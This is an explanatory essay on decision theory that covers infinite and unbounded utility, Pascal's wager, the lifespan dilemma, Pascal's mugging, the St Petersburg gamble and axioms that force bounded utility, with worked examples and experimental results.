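The ratio can exist even when the indifference probability does not, because Bartha defines it from preferences alone. As p rises from 0 to 1, the gamble (A, p, C) changes from worse than B to better than B. U(B, A; C) is the value of p at which this switch happens, and U(A, B; C) is its reciprocal. When A is salvation (S), the gamble is better than B at every p above 0, so the switch happens at 0. Therefore U(B, S; C) = 0, and U(S, B; C) is 1/0, which Bartha sets equal to ∞. Valuing salvation infinitely relative to B thus means preferring any chance of salvation,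 with C otherwise, to B.

Using every axiom except continuity, Bartha proves that a lottery's relative utility is the probability-weighted average of the relative utilities of its prizes. His rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. Relative to salvation, salvation itself scores 1 and ordinary outcomes score 0, so a half chance of salvation scores 0.5 and a one-in-a-million chance scores 0.000001. If wagering brings salvation with probability q, then wagering outright scores q, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager scores q/2 if tails means no chance of salvation.

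This restores the preference for a larger chance, but B still has no indifference probability. At p = 0 the gamble is just C, which is worse than B, and at any higher p the gamble is better than B. The scores also don't reflect differences between ordinary outcomes, so (S, 0.5, B) and (S, 0.5, C) both score 0.5. Bartha handles such ties by removing any option that another dominates, which here leaves (S, 0.5, B) because its losing prize is better.

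Bartha assumes independence from the start, and the preference for a larger chance of salvation follows from that assumption. The infinite ratio likewise only reflects the person's existing willingness to sacrifice any ordinary good for any chance of salvation. Bartha accepts that Pascal's argument does not work for someone who lacks this preference. Relative utilities therefore show that Pascal's preferences are coherent, which is much less than Pascal wanted to prove.

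Bartha also claims to escape Hájek's dilemma. Salvation is infinitely valuable relative to every earthly good, and no ratio can be greater than ∞. One can still imagine an outcome infinitely better than salvation, but the ratios don't imply that one exists.

### Infinite numbers that obey arithmetic

Another repair replaces ∞ with an infinite number that behaves like an ordinary one. The *hyperreal numbers* include the real numbers along with infinite and infinitely small ones. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) constructs them from endless sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents the number 5, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. The terms of the second sequence eventually exceed 5 and stay above it, so ω is greater than 5. It is greater than every other real number for the same reason. Halving each term gives ω/2, which is infinite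 but smaller than ω. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents 1/ω, an *infinitesimal*, which is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

John Conway's *surreal numbers*, which Hájek uses, come from a different construction but also include ω/2, ω + 1 and 1/ω.

If salvation has utility ω, a half chance of it is worth ω/2 and a one-in-a-million chance is worth ω/1,000,000, so the larger chance is better. The outcome if the gamble is lost also matters, because (S, 0.5, B) is worth ω/2 + 0.5 and (S, 0.5, C) is worth only ω/2. These utilities satisfy independence. But continuity requires a p for which B ~ (S, p, C), which means pω = 1, or p = 1/ω, and no ordinary probability is that small. Ord considers it reasonable either to give up continuity or to restate it to allow infinitesimal probabilities.

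The restated axiom leads to a theorem that answers McClennen. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) shows that, given a technical condition, preferences over lotteries with hyperreal probabilities have a hyperreal utility function exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and an infinitesimal version of continuity. Herzberg did not see how to prove a similar theorem for surreal utilities, but *Surreal Decisions* (2021) contains one.

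A questioner could not use such a theorem to measure the utility of salvation, because nobody can offer a gamble with a 1/ω chance of winning. If salvation is the only infinitely good outcome, utilities of ω, 2ω and ω² all give the same ranking of ordinary gambles. The gamble with the larger chance of salvation ranks higher, and ordinary prizes break ties, as in a lexicographic ranking. Ord lists the lack of a principled reason for choosing ω as one of the approach's problems.

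The surreal and lexicographic rankings differ when probabilities can be infinitesimal. Suppose someone considers infinitely many possible gods, has no reason to favour any of them, and gives each a probability of 1/ω. As Hájek shows, the chance of salvation from wagering for one of them then has a surreal value of 1/ω × ω = 1 unit, and what the person gives up by wagering may be worth more. The lexicographic ranking still places wagering first, because it puts any chance of salvation above any earthly good.

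Herzberg also constructs a scale whose top value stays the same when any real number is added but shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1. Hájek had seen no way to combine these two features. But Herzberg's theorem for this scale applies only to people who are indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation, so B and C have to be equally good. Herzberg also doubts that salvation is the best possible outcome, since a saved person might be better off still if their loved ones were saved too.

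### Lehmann's surgery example

Infinite utility can also arise in medicine. A patient will die within weeks without an operation, which will either give them a long and happy life or kill them immediately. Lehmann argues in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* that the patient can rationally prefer the operation at any chance of success above zero. Compared with a long life, the difference between dying now and dying in a few weeks may seem insignificant. Continuity then fails as it does for salvation, because the gamble is better than the middle outcome, death within weeks, however small the chance of winning.

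Lehmann gives the long life an infinite hyperreal utility but changes how we compare utilities. For positive numbers, x counts as larger than y only if (x − y)/x is at least some positive real number. Suppose a successful operation gives the long life, with utility ω, and a failed one causes immediate death, with utility 1. An operation with a half chance of success has expected utility ω/2 + 0.5, and one with a quarter chance has ω/4 + 0.75. The difference is about half of the larger number, so the patient prefers the operation with the better chance.

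Suppose two operations each have a half chance of success, but the patient lives a few weeks longer if the second fails than if the first does. The operations are worth ω/2 + 0.5 and ω/2 + 1. The difference is infinitesimal compared with either number, so the patient is indifferent between them, which violates independence.

Lehmann accepts this result. Someone who buys a lottery ticket in the hope of a holiday in Hawaii may not care whether the other tickets win a magazine or nothing. Such indifference is plausible for a magazine, but a patient might well want the extra weeks, and would choose them over immediate death if no operation were possible. Lehmann claims only that indifference is permissible here, and a patient who isn't indifferent can use the usual ordering of the hyperreals instead.

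Giving one outcome infinite utility is different from making utility unbounded. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* uses this distinction to answer an objection from Robert Aumann. If utility were unbounded, however small the chance of winning, some prize would make a gamble between that prize and death better than a long and happy life. Aumann found this unreasonable. But if the long life has infinite utility and no outcome is better, no such prize exists.

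| How salvation is valued | Is a half chance better than one in a million? | Does a better losing prize improve the lottery? | Does some ordinary chance of salvation match B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | no | no | no |
| ∞, with Schlesinger's tie-breaker | yes | no | no |
| Large finite number | yes | yes | yes |
| Bartha's relative utilities | yes | yes, after breaking a tie | no |
| Hyperreal or surreal ω | yes | yes | no |
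| ω, with Lehmann's comparison | yes | no | no |

### Several infinitely good outcomes

Pascal considered only one god, but others might offer infinite rewards too. If each reward has utility ∞, wagering for any of these gods has the same expected utility. Relative utilities break the tie. If the rewards are equally good and two gods have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, the wagers score 0.03 and 0.02, so the person should wager for the more probable god. Hyperreal utilities give the same answer, since 0.03ω is greater than 0.02ω.

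The advice can change if some gods reward people for not believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. It also suggests that a pleasure machine might give everyone infinite utility, whatever they believe. The machine adds the same chance of an infinite reward to every option, so it does not affect the ranking if a larger chance of that reward counts as better than a smaller one. But if the perverse master is probable enough, disbelief becomes the better wager. Bartha accepts that the choice now depends on the person's probabilities. Pascal's original argument was attractive because it seemed to work for any probability above zero.

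The rewards may also differ in value. In Bartha's example, a god called Argle offers an endless life with finite happiness at each moment, and a god called Bargle offers one with infinite happiness at each moment. The decision can now depend on how much better Bargle's heaven is. If Argle's heaven had utility ω and Bargle's had only 2ω, the person should wager for Bargle when Bargle is more than half as probable as Argle.

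We can find this ratio of two with ordinary gambles if the losing prize is C, because Argle's heaven is then exactly as good as a half chance of Bargle's. With B as the losing prize, however, exact indifference is again impossible. A half chance is worth ω + 0.5, which is slightly too good, and any smaller ordinary chance is infinitely worse than Argle's heaven.

If Bargle's heaven has utility ω², any ordinary chance of it is infinitely better than Argle's heaven for certain. Someone with these utilities must give up a guaranteed endless happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the better one, with an ordinary life otherwise. Bartha allows this preference but recommends the *Parallax Postulate* instead. Under this postulate, two infinitely good outcomes have a relative utility of 1 when viewed from an ordinary life, just as two very distant stars appear fixed relative to each other as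 the earth moves. Someone who accepts it will never risk ending up with an ordinary life to exchange one heaven for a better one.

Bartha presents the postulate as prudent advice, without arguing for it. It is the same attitude as refusing to risk death for a dollar, and it has a similar drawback. If Argle is more probable than Bargle by one in a trillion, the person must wager for Argle, however much better Bargle's heaven is. The postulate also depends on what the person stands to lose. An angel who already has a lesser kind of immortality risks much less by trying for Bargle's heaven, and Bartha thinks the angel may reasonably accept any chance of it.

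If damnation has utility −∞, a wager that might lead to either heaven or hell has expected utility ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Bartha avoids this by measuring relative utilities from damnation, the worst outcome. If each god rewards only their own followers and damns everyone else, the person should again choose the more probable god.

Suppose instead that Argle damns everyone who does not wager for Argle, while Bargle rewards followers and damns nobody. Under the Parallax Postulate, all outcomes other than damnation are equally good relative to damnation, so the person must wager for Argle even if Bargle is a trillion times more probable. If we instead assign hyperreal utilities of ω to either god's heaven and −ω to damnation, the person should wager for Bargle if it is more than twice as probable as Argle.

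## Ever longer lives at ever smaller chances

Finite rewards can also lead someone to stake a good life on a tiny chance. Suppose a person is certain to live 100 happy years. A completely reliable stranger offers to make that life ten times as long, in return for a 1 per cent cut in the chance of getting it. If the gamble fails, the person dies within the hour. A 99 per cent chance of 1,000 years looks much better than 100 years for certain, so the person accepts. The stranger then keeps repeating the offer.

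| Offers accepted | Length of life if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 years | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10¹² years | 0.904 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² years | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰² years | 0.000043 |

After someone accepts 1,000 offers, their chance of surviving the hour is about one in 23,000. Most people would rather have kept the 100 years. Yet each offer multiplied the expected years of life by 9.9, and no particular offer seems clearly worth refusing.

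In *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the steps even more tempting. The person starts with an 80 per cent chance of living for a number of years written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros. For a penny, the stranger cuts this chance by one part in a million, and the number of years in the old lifespan becomes the number of zeros in the new one. Later offers are free, and after about 2.3 billion of them the chance of survival is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The stranger then offers to restore the original gamble for another penny, so anyone who agrees has paid two pennies for the gamble they had at the start.

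Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai. Dai objected to unbounded utility because it would make someone swap the 80 per cent chance for a tiny chance of a long enough life. Yudkowsky added the series of small steps, which makes the swap harder to refuse.

The person holds that each gamble is better than the one before and that the last is worse than the first, which violates transitivity. Transitivity is enough to show the conflict here because the person judges every offer directly. The argument about Temkin's list of incomes also needed substitution of equivalents or some other principle for combining gambles.

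### How slowly must utility grow?

Yudkowsky points out that the offers may still be worth taking even if each extra year matters less than the last. If utility is only the logarithm of lifespan, the first offer still raises utility from ten billion to a number with ten billion zeros.

Suppose utility grows far more slowly than that, so that each of Yudkowsky's offers adds just one unit to the value of surviving. If surviving is now worth h units and dying is worth 0, the person accepts the next offer when

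0.999999 × (h + 1) > h,

which holds as long as h is below 999,999. If h starts at 3, they stop after about a million offers, with a 29 per cent chance of survival. But their utility still has no ceiling, so a stranger with bigger prizes can lead them further. Yudkowsky's stranger has a second series ready, in which the first offer alone adds more years than the whole of the first series.

Only a ceiling on utility stops every such series. For example, suppose a life of t more years has utility t/(t + 100). A hundred years has utility 0.5, 1,000 years 0.909 and 10,000 years 0.990, and no lifespan reaches 1. Someone with these utilities accepts the first two offers in the table, which leaves them with a 98.01 per cent chance of 10,000 years and an expected utility of 0.9704. They refuse the third offer because another 1 per cent cut would lower the chance to 97.03 per cent, and the expected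 utility would then be below 0.9703 however long the new life is.

### Seven coin tosses

The chance can also fall in a few large steps. In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses coin tosses to defend choosing a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one life for certain.

Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. Saving one life is then as good as a half chance of saving two. By independence, we can replace the two lives with a half chance of saving four, so saving one life is as good as a quarter chance of saving four. After seven tosses, it is as good as a 1/128 chance of saving 128. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 is a higher chance of saving more people, so it must be better than saving one life for certain.

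Someone might accept each toss alone but refuse to commit to two in a row. Carlsmith answers with a money pump. If this person holds a ticket for two tosses, they will pay a dollar to cancel the second. If the first toss then lands heads, as it does half the time, they will pay another dollar to restore the second, wasting two dollars in total.

Another of Carlsmith's arguments uses an urn with 100 balls. Drawing ball 1 saves 1,000 people, including Bob, and drawing any other ball saves nobody. It makes no difference to Bob whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since they are equally likely. We can therefore move people one at a time until each ball saves ten, and saving ten lives for certain is clearly better than saving one. This assumes that the value of saving Bob doesn't depend on how many others the same ball saves, which is false if saving lives has diminishing value.

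After thirty tosses, saving one life would be as good as about a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion. The person can demand more than a doubling at each toss, but this only makes the prizes larger. The chain stops only if they reach a number of lives that they wouldn't risk on a coin toss for any larger number, which means their utility has a ceiling. Carlsmith accepts the argument for the 1 per cent chance, but regards its extension to arbitrarily small chances as a red flag and a reason to take bounded utility seriously.

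### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a devil who makes 50,000 such trades with a dying person in an hour. They prove that every way of ranking these gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- It is *reckless*. For any finite prize x, however good, and any chance p above zero, there is a finite prize y so large that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
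- It is *timid*. However strictly we define a slight cut in probability, there is a prize x and a slight cut from p to q such that no finite prize at q is better than x at p.
- It is not transitive.

If a ranking is not timid, then on some definition of a slight cut in the chance of winning, a large enough prize can always make up for the cut. We can start with x for certain and make one slight cut after another, raising the prize enough each time to make the new gamble better than the last. After finitely many cuts, the chance is down to p. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than x for certain, so the ranking is reckless.

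The cuts need not shrink so quickly that the chance approaches some level, such as 0.5, without ever falling below it. A cut from just above 0.5 to 0.5 itself must count as slight, and so must some further cut from 0.5.

In expected utility theory, the choice between timidity and recklessness depends on whether utility has an upper limit. If death has utility 0, a chance p of life y, with death otherwise, is better than life x for certain when u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. Some y always meets this condition if utility has no limit, but if utility can't exceed M, no y meets it once p falls below u(x)/M.

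The proof doesn't assume independence, so giving up independence doesn't avoid the problem. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory, for instance, lets cautious people give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. A chance p of y then has value r(p) × u(y), where r(p) may be much smaller than p but is still above zero. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize still makes the gamble preferable, however small the chance of winning it.

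Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident in that option. Yudkowsky's example of the two pennies illustrates the usual objection to rejecting transitivity.

### The price of a ceiling

The person whose utility is t/(t + 100) seemed sensible when refusing the third offer, but the same function has strange implications for very long lives. Going from 10¹⁰ years to 10⁸⁰ years raises their utility by about 10⁻⁸, about as much as living another 32 seconds instead of dying at once does.

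Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first brings 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second brings 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra years, and the first gamble is better.

They also show that a timid person must sometimes refuse a huge and likely gain to avoid a small and unlikely loss. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a changed version, a win would save 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 the other 1 per cent, when the rescue partly fails. This looks like an excellent change. A second change would raise 10,000 to 100,000 and lower 999 to 998. Each change multiplies the larger number of lives by ten and loses just one life in an outcome that is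 99 times less likely. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and nobody is saved if the rescue fails. A timid person may find the original raffle at least as good as this. If so, and if their preferences are transitive, they must reject at least one of the changes.

Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose another galaxy has a chance p of containing n good lives, whatever we do. One option creates N lives here if that galaxy is inhabited. Another creates n lives here with a much smaller chance q, and only if that galaxy is empty. Counting both places, the first option gives a chance p of n + N lives, and the second gives a chance p + q of n lives. Someone who is timid about the number of lives must judge the first option no better than the second in some such case, even when N is a trillion times n and p is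 a trillion times q. If nobody could have lived in the other galaxy, the first option would clearly be better.

A ceiling on the value of saving other people can also lead us to choose an option that all of those people oppose. In one of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 people are drowning. We can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of being saved under the first option and a 1 per cent chance under the second, so they all want us to choose the second.

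The same reasoning applies to much smaller chances. Suppose a trillion people are in danger, and we can either save one at random or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone. The gamble makes each person a thousand times more likely to survive. But if no number of lives is worth more than a million times one life, the gamble is worth at most a thousandth of a life, and we should reject it even though everyone in danger would prefer it. Someone who puts a ceiling only on the value of their own lifespan avoids this objection, because nobody else is involved.

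A ceiling on utility does not rule out every long shot either. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, people in a utopia have good records showing that the past was equally happy, but they cannot quite exclude a conspiracy theory that it was terrible. They can either modestly benefit everyone alive, or benefit a few people, but only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second option may therefore be better, even though it almost certainly helps nobody.

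### The price of having no ceiling

Aumann's objection to unbounded utility, in *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977), goes directly to the gamble at the end of the sequence. If death is worth 0 and utility has no ceiling, some prize is worth more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as a long and happy life. A one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of that prize, with death otherwise, would then be better than the long and happy life. Aumann found this unreasonable, and Lehmann finds the objection very convincing.

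The prize need not be money, so we can't answer Aumann by saying that money is worth less to people as they get richer. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Aumann suggests prizes such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain, which are open-ended activities that could lead to entirely new sensations. Anyone who replies that no such activity could be worth 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as a long and happy life concedes that utility has a ceiling.

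Hayden Wilkinson, who defends accepting tiny chances of enormous prizes, calls this attitude *fanaticism*, which is nearly the same as recklessness. Defenders can say that Aumann's intuition is unreliable because nobody can imagine such a prize. People may also suspect a trick or doubt the stated probability, even when the example rules this out. Beckstead and Thomas take this reply seriously, but it applies to both sides. If we can't grasp the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ years and 10¹⁰¹ years, our feeling that the later offers are bargains is also suspect.

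Other arguments for a ceiling involve exploitation. Van der Rijt argues in *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus* that the perfectly rational agent of economic theory can be led to take part freely in an activity certain to ruin it if and only if its utility is unbounded. In the lifespan sequence, by contrast, the chance of survival stays above zero after any finite number of offers, so ruin is never certain. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also defends bounded utility, but concedes that the proof it discusses needs infinitely many bets, which nobody has time to make.

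Recklessness about finite prizes also leads to something like Pascal's attitude to salvation. A reckless person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite life to 100 years for certain. If an endless happy life is better still, they must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that. The same reasoning applies to any chance of the endless life, however small, and any finite life for certain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that can either build a finite utopia or search for a way to produce infinite value. Reckless people would probably put nearly all their resources into the search, even as they became more and more certain that it would fail.

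In practice, the two aims might not conflict much, because a flourishing civilisation may be the best way to produce large finite benefits and may also have the best chance of discovering an infinite one, if any exists. But the reasons for ordinary choices would still change. The main reason to avoid smoking might be that a longer life gives someone more time to find infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

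### Uncertainty about the ceiling

A person may be unsure whether value has a ceiling. Suppose they divide their confidence among several theories of value, each of which ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function. They want their own preferences to follow expected utility too. They also want to respect agreement, so if every theory they take seriously ranks one gamble at least as high as another, and at least one ranks it higher, they prefer it. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem then implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the others, apart from an arbitrary constant:

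u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where all the weights are positive. If only the last theory has no ceiling, αₙuₙ still grows without limit, however small αₙ is. The other terms cannot hold it back if all the theories agree that larger prizes are at least as good. The person is therefore reckless, even if they are almost sure that recklessness is wrong.

Beckstead and Thomas note that one can treat this as an objection to using expected utility to handle uncertainty about values. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. A person who does so can ignore the reckless theory, but also ignores every other theory they think might be right.

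### Ignoring small chances

Many people would ignore a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If they also maximize expected utility, their utility must be bounded, and we can calculate the bound.

Suppose someone prefers x to y, and no chance of p or less can reverse this preference. They still choose x when it comes with a chance p of some terrible outcome a, and y comes with the same chance of some wonderful outcome b. Then

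(1 − p)·u(x) + p·u(a) ≥ (1 − p)·u(y) + p·u(b).

Rearranging gives

u(b) − u(a) ≤ [(1 − p)/p] × [u(x) − u(y)].

This holds for every a and b, so the range of the person's utilities is at most (1 − p)/p times the difference in utility between x and y.

For example, suppose someone ignores every one-in-a-million chance when choosing between keeping £5 and losing it. If the £5 is worth one unit, their best and worst possible outcomes are at most 999,999 units apart. The person who is only just willing to cross a road for a £5 note puts their death 9,999,999 units below their present life, so they can't also ignore every one-in-a-million chance when £5 is at stake.

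The same reasoning applies to claims about enormous utilities. Suppose someone says a prize is worth 10¹⁰⁰ units to them, but refuses a gamble that gives a one-in-10¹⁰ chance of the prize and a loss of 10¹⁰ units otherwise. By their own figures, the gamble is worth about 10⁹⁰ units. If they follow expected utility and stand by the refusal, the prize is worth at most about 10²⁰ units to them.

Anyone who says a prize has a utility of 10¹⁰⁰ is making a claim about which gambles a person would accept, and they may be wrong. The prize may contain 10¹⁰⁰ times as many years or lives as another without having 10¹⁰⁰ times the utility. But someone who really would accept all these gambles isn't mistaken about their preferences, so this doesn't show that everyone's utility is bounded.

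One can also give up expected utility and ignore small chances. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas object that whether an outcome is improbable depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who ignored all of them would see no value in the gamble.

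To avoid this problem, Beckstead and Thomas formulate *tail discounting*, which uses a small probability threshold, such as 0.00001. A gamble's extreme outcomes are those so good that the chance of doing at least as well is below the threshold, or so bad that the chance of doing at least as badly is below it. The person compares gambles by their other outcomes and uses the extreme ones only to break ties.

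This rule gives ordinary results for coin tosses but very odd ones near the threshold. A chance just below 0.00001 of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above 0.00001 of creating one good life. The threshold also fails to remove objectionable long shots. If value has no ceiling, the person will still give up any finite good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

### Pascal's mugging

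steven0461 and Yudkowsky point out in *Lifespan Dilemma* that the person knows the probabilities in the lifespan sequence but not in *Pascal's mugging*, a related problem. In the mugging, a stranger asks for £5 and promises to use extraordinary powers to provide a reward worth N units, where N can be as large as the stranger likes. If £5 is worth one unit, and the reward would not come otherwise, the person should pay when the chance that the stranger is honest is greater than 1/N.

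Doubting larger promises more would avoid the mugging only if the probability fell at least as fast as N rises, and it is hard to see why it should. A few extra symbols can turn a large number into a vastly larger one while making the stranger's story only slightly more complicated. We could lower the probability of any story in proportion to the reward it promises, but this needs some justification apart from avoiding the mugging. Giving the story a probability of zero would also work, but then, under the usual rule for revising probabilities, no later evidence could change the person's mind, not even a tour of another universe.

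Another reply is that keeping the £5, or giving it to charity, might be just as likely to bring about the same reward. The chances would then cancel out, but only if they were almost exactly equal. If paying the stranger has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing a reward of 10⁴⁰ units, and the alternative has a chance only 10⁻³⁰ lower, paying is still better by 10¹⁰ units.

A person with bounded utility can refuse without settling any of this. If no reward is worth more than a million units, they keep the £5 unless they think there is at least a one-in-a-million chance that the stranger is honest. A higher ceiling protects them less, since with a ceiling of a billion units, a one-in-100-million chance could be enough to make them pay. The stranger might instead threaten centuries of torture. The person can resist every such threat at a low enough probability only if their utility also has a floor.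 Beckstead and Thomas find a floor especially hard to accept, because further years of suffering do not seem any less bad than earlier ones.

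## The St Petersburg gamble

The St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, unlike nearly all the gambles so far. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 units of utility if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The probability that it takes n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, and the player then wins 2ⁿ units. Each possible prize adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite.

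The gamble began as a puzzle about money. If the prizes are 2ⁿ ducats, the expected winnings are infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli sent a version with a die to another mathematician in 1713, and Gabriel Cramer introduced the coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published an answer in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the gamble its name. He argued that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. For example, if utility is the logarithm of the prize, the gamble is worth exactly 4 ducats.

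This answer depends on the prizes. If they are instead 4, 16, 256, 65,536 ducats and so on, each the square of the last, their logarithms to base 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. If utility has no upper limit, large enough prizes can always make the expected utility infinite, so the problem is best stated in units of utility.

### What people offer for shortened versions

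Nobody can honestly offer the full game for money, because the prize might exceed all the money in the world. Experimenters therefore limit the prizes or the number of tosses. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) reports a survey of 361 people, mostly students, at a university restaurant in Hannover. The prizes were €1, €2, €4 and so on, up to a maximum that varied between six groups. Each person saw the prizes and probabilities for one version and stated the most they would pay to play.

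| Highest prize | Expected prize | Median offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 | €1.39 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 | €2.58 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 | €3.56 |
| €50 | €3.78 | €3 | €3.17 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 | €4.82 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 | €5.91 |

Offers did not differ significantly among the four versions with the largest top prizes. These offers were hypothetical, and when the researchers then offered to sell the gamble for €5, only 19 of the 99 people who had offered at least €5 bought it. But auctions in Granada, where students bid their own money, gave a similar result. The median bid was €1.10 with a top prize of €16, €1.58 with €32 and €2.00 with €1,024. Only the bids for the €16 version were significantly lower than the others.

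Neugebauer concludes that people ignore chances smaller than 1 in 32, as Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested. An expected-utility maximiser who always did this would have bounded utility. However, diminishing value could explain the results equally well. Someone who values each prize by its logarithm would offer €1.96 for the €32 version and €2.00 for the €1,000 version, and a survey of this size could not detect a four-cent difference.

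*On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) reports an experiment in which 30 people in Magdeburg were offered nine versions of the gamble, with a maximum of one to nine tosses. The prize was €2ⁿ if the first heads came on toss n, and nothing if the coin never landed heads. Each version cost 25 cents less than its expected prize, and one of each person's nine decisions, chosen at random, was carried out with real money. The share who agreed to play fell from 87 per cent for one toss to 53 per cent for five and 17 per cent for nine. The nine-toss version cost €8.75, and buyers would lose money about 88 per cent of the time.

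These findings are about how people treat modest gambles on money. They don't show whether utility can be unbounded, because any utilities are consistent when the number of prizes is finite.

### Better than every one of its prizes

Let G be the full gamble, with prizes in units of utility. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, compare it with a shortened game that stops after n tosses and pays nothing if none of them lands heads. The shortened game has an expected utility of n units, so it is as good as n units for certain. G always pays at least as much as the shortened game and sometimes pays more, so by dominance G is better than n units for certain. This holds for every n, so G is better than any finite number of units, including every prize it could pay.

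No outcome is exactly as good as G. Any outcome worth a finite number of units is worse than G. An infinitely good outcome, such as salvation, is better than any finite number of units, so it is better than every prize in G and, by dominance, better than G itself.

No outcome we could add would be exactly as good as G, because the same argument would apply to it. By contrast, a one-in-six chance of a dollar may not be worth exactly as much as any existing coin, but we can imagine a coin that would match it. Hyperreal or surreal numbers can't provide a utility for G either, since an outcome with that utility would have to be as good as G. Only another lottery could match G, such as a second ticket for the same game.

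If people can have preferences about G, continuity also fails. Let B be worth 2 units and C be worth 1. Continuity requires some p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which B ~ (G, p, C). But for any such p, the right-hand side is worth more than 2 units even if we replace G with a shortened game of more than 2/p tosses. The gamble (G, p, C) is therefore better than B at every p above 0, just as it was when the prize was salvation. Here, though, no single outcome causes the failure, because each prize in G satisfies continuity when we consider it separately.

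We can't combine unbounded utility with continuity and also allow every lottery with infinitely many prizes. Unbounded utility provides the prizes for the St Petersburg gamble, which violates continuity. Allowing only lotteries with finitely many prizes rules out this gamble, but it also rules out every other game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads.

A ceiling on utility solves the problem without excluding any lotteries. Suppose the prizes are 2, 4, 8, … years of life, and a life of t more years has utility t/(t + 100). The expected utility is then 1/102 + 1/104 + 1/108 + …, or about 0.062. The gamble is as good as about six and a half years for certain.

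### Savage's axioms and Wakker's alternative

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences between *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. His axioms require people to rank all acts, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms imply bounded utility.

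The reason is the last axiom, P7. Roughly, it requires that an act be at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could have. Suppose utility is unbounded, so that G is one of the acts, and let G⁺ be the same gamble with its smallest prize raised from 2 units to 3. The player has a one-half chance of winning this prize, so G⁺ is better than G. But G is better than every finite prize, including every prize in G⁺, so P7 makes G at least as good as G⁺. To avoid this contradiction, utility must have an upper bound. A similar argument with losses shows that it must also have a lower bound.

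Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, point out that Savage's axioms other than P7 allow unbounded utility when acts have finitely many outcomes. Savage needed P7 to deal with acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, blames completeness instead. In Wakker's version, a person has to rank only some acts. These include all acts with finitely many outcomes, and any other ranked act must be exactly as good as one of these. This excludes G, which is better than every act with finitely many outcomes. Wakker also requires *truncation-continuity*. Roughly, if we replace all of an act's outcomes above some level with an outcome at that level, we must be able to make the change in the act's value as small as we like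 by choosing a high enough level. The same must be possible for its worst outcomes, using a low enough level.

With these restrictions, preferences can follow expected utility even if utility has no upper bound. For example, a gamble that pays n units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ has no largest prize, but its expected utility is 2, so the theory can include it. Nicolaus Bernoulli's letter contained a similar problem, in which the prize grew by one coin at a time and the expected value was finite.

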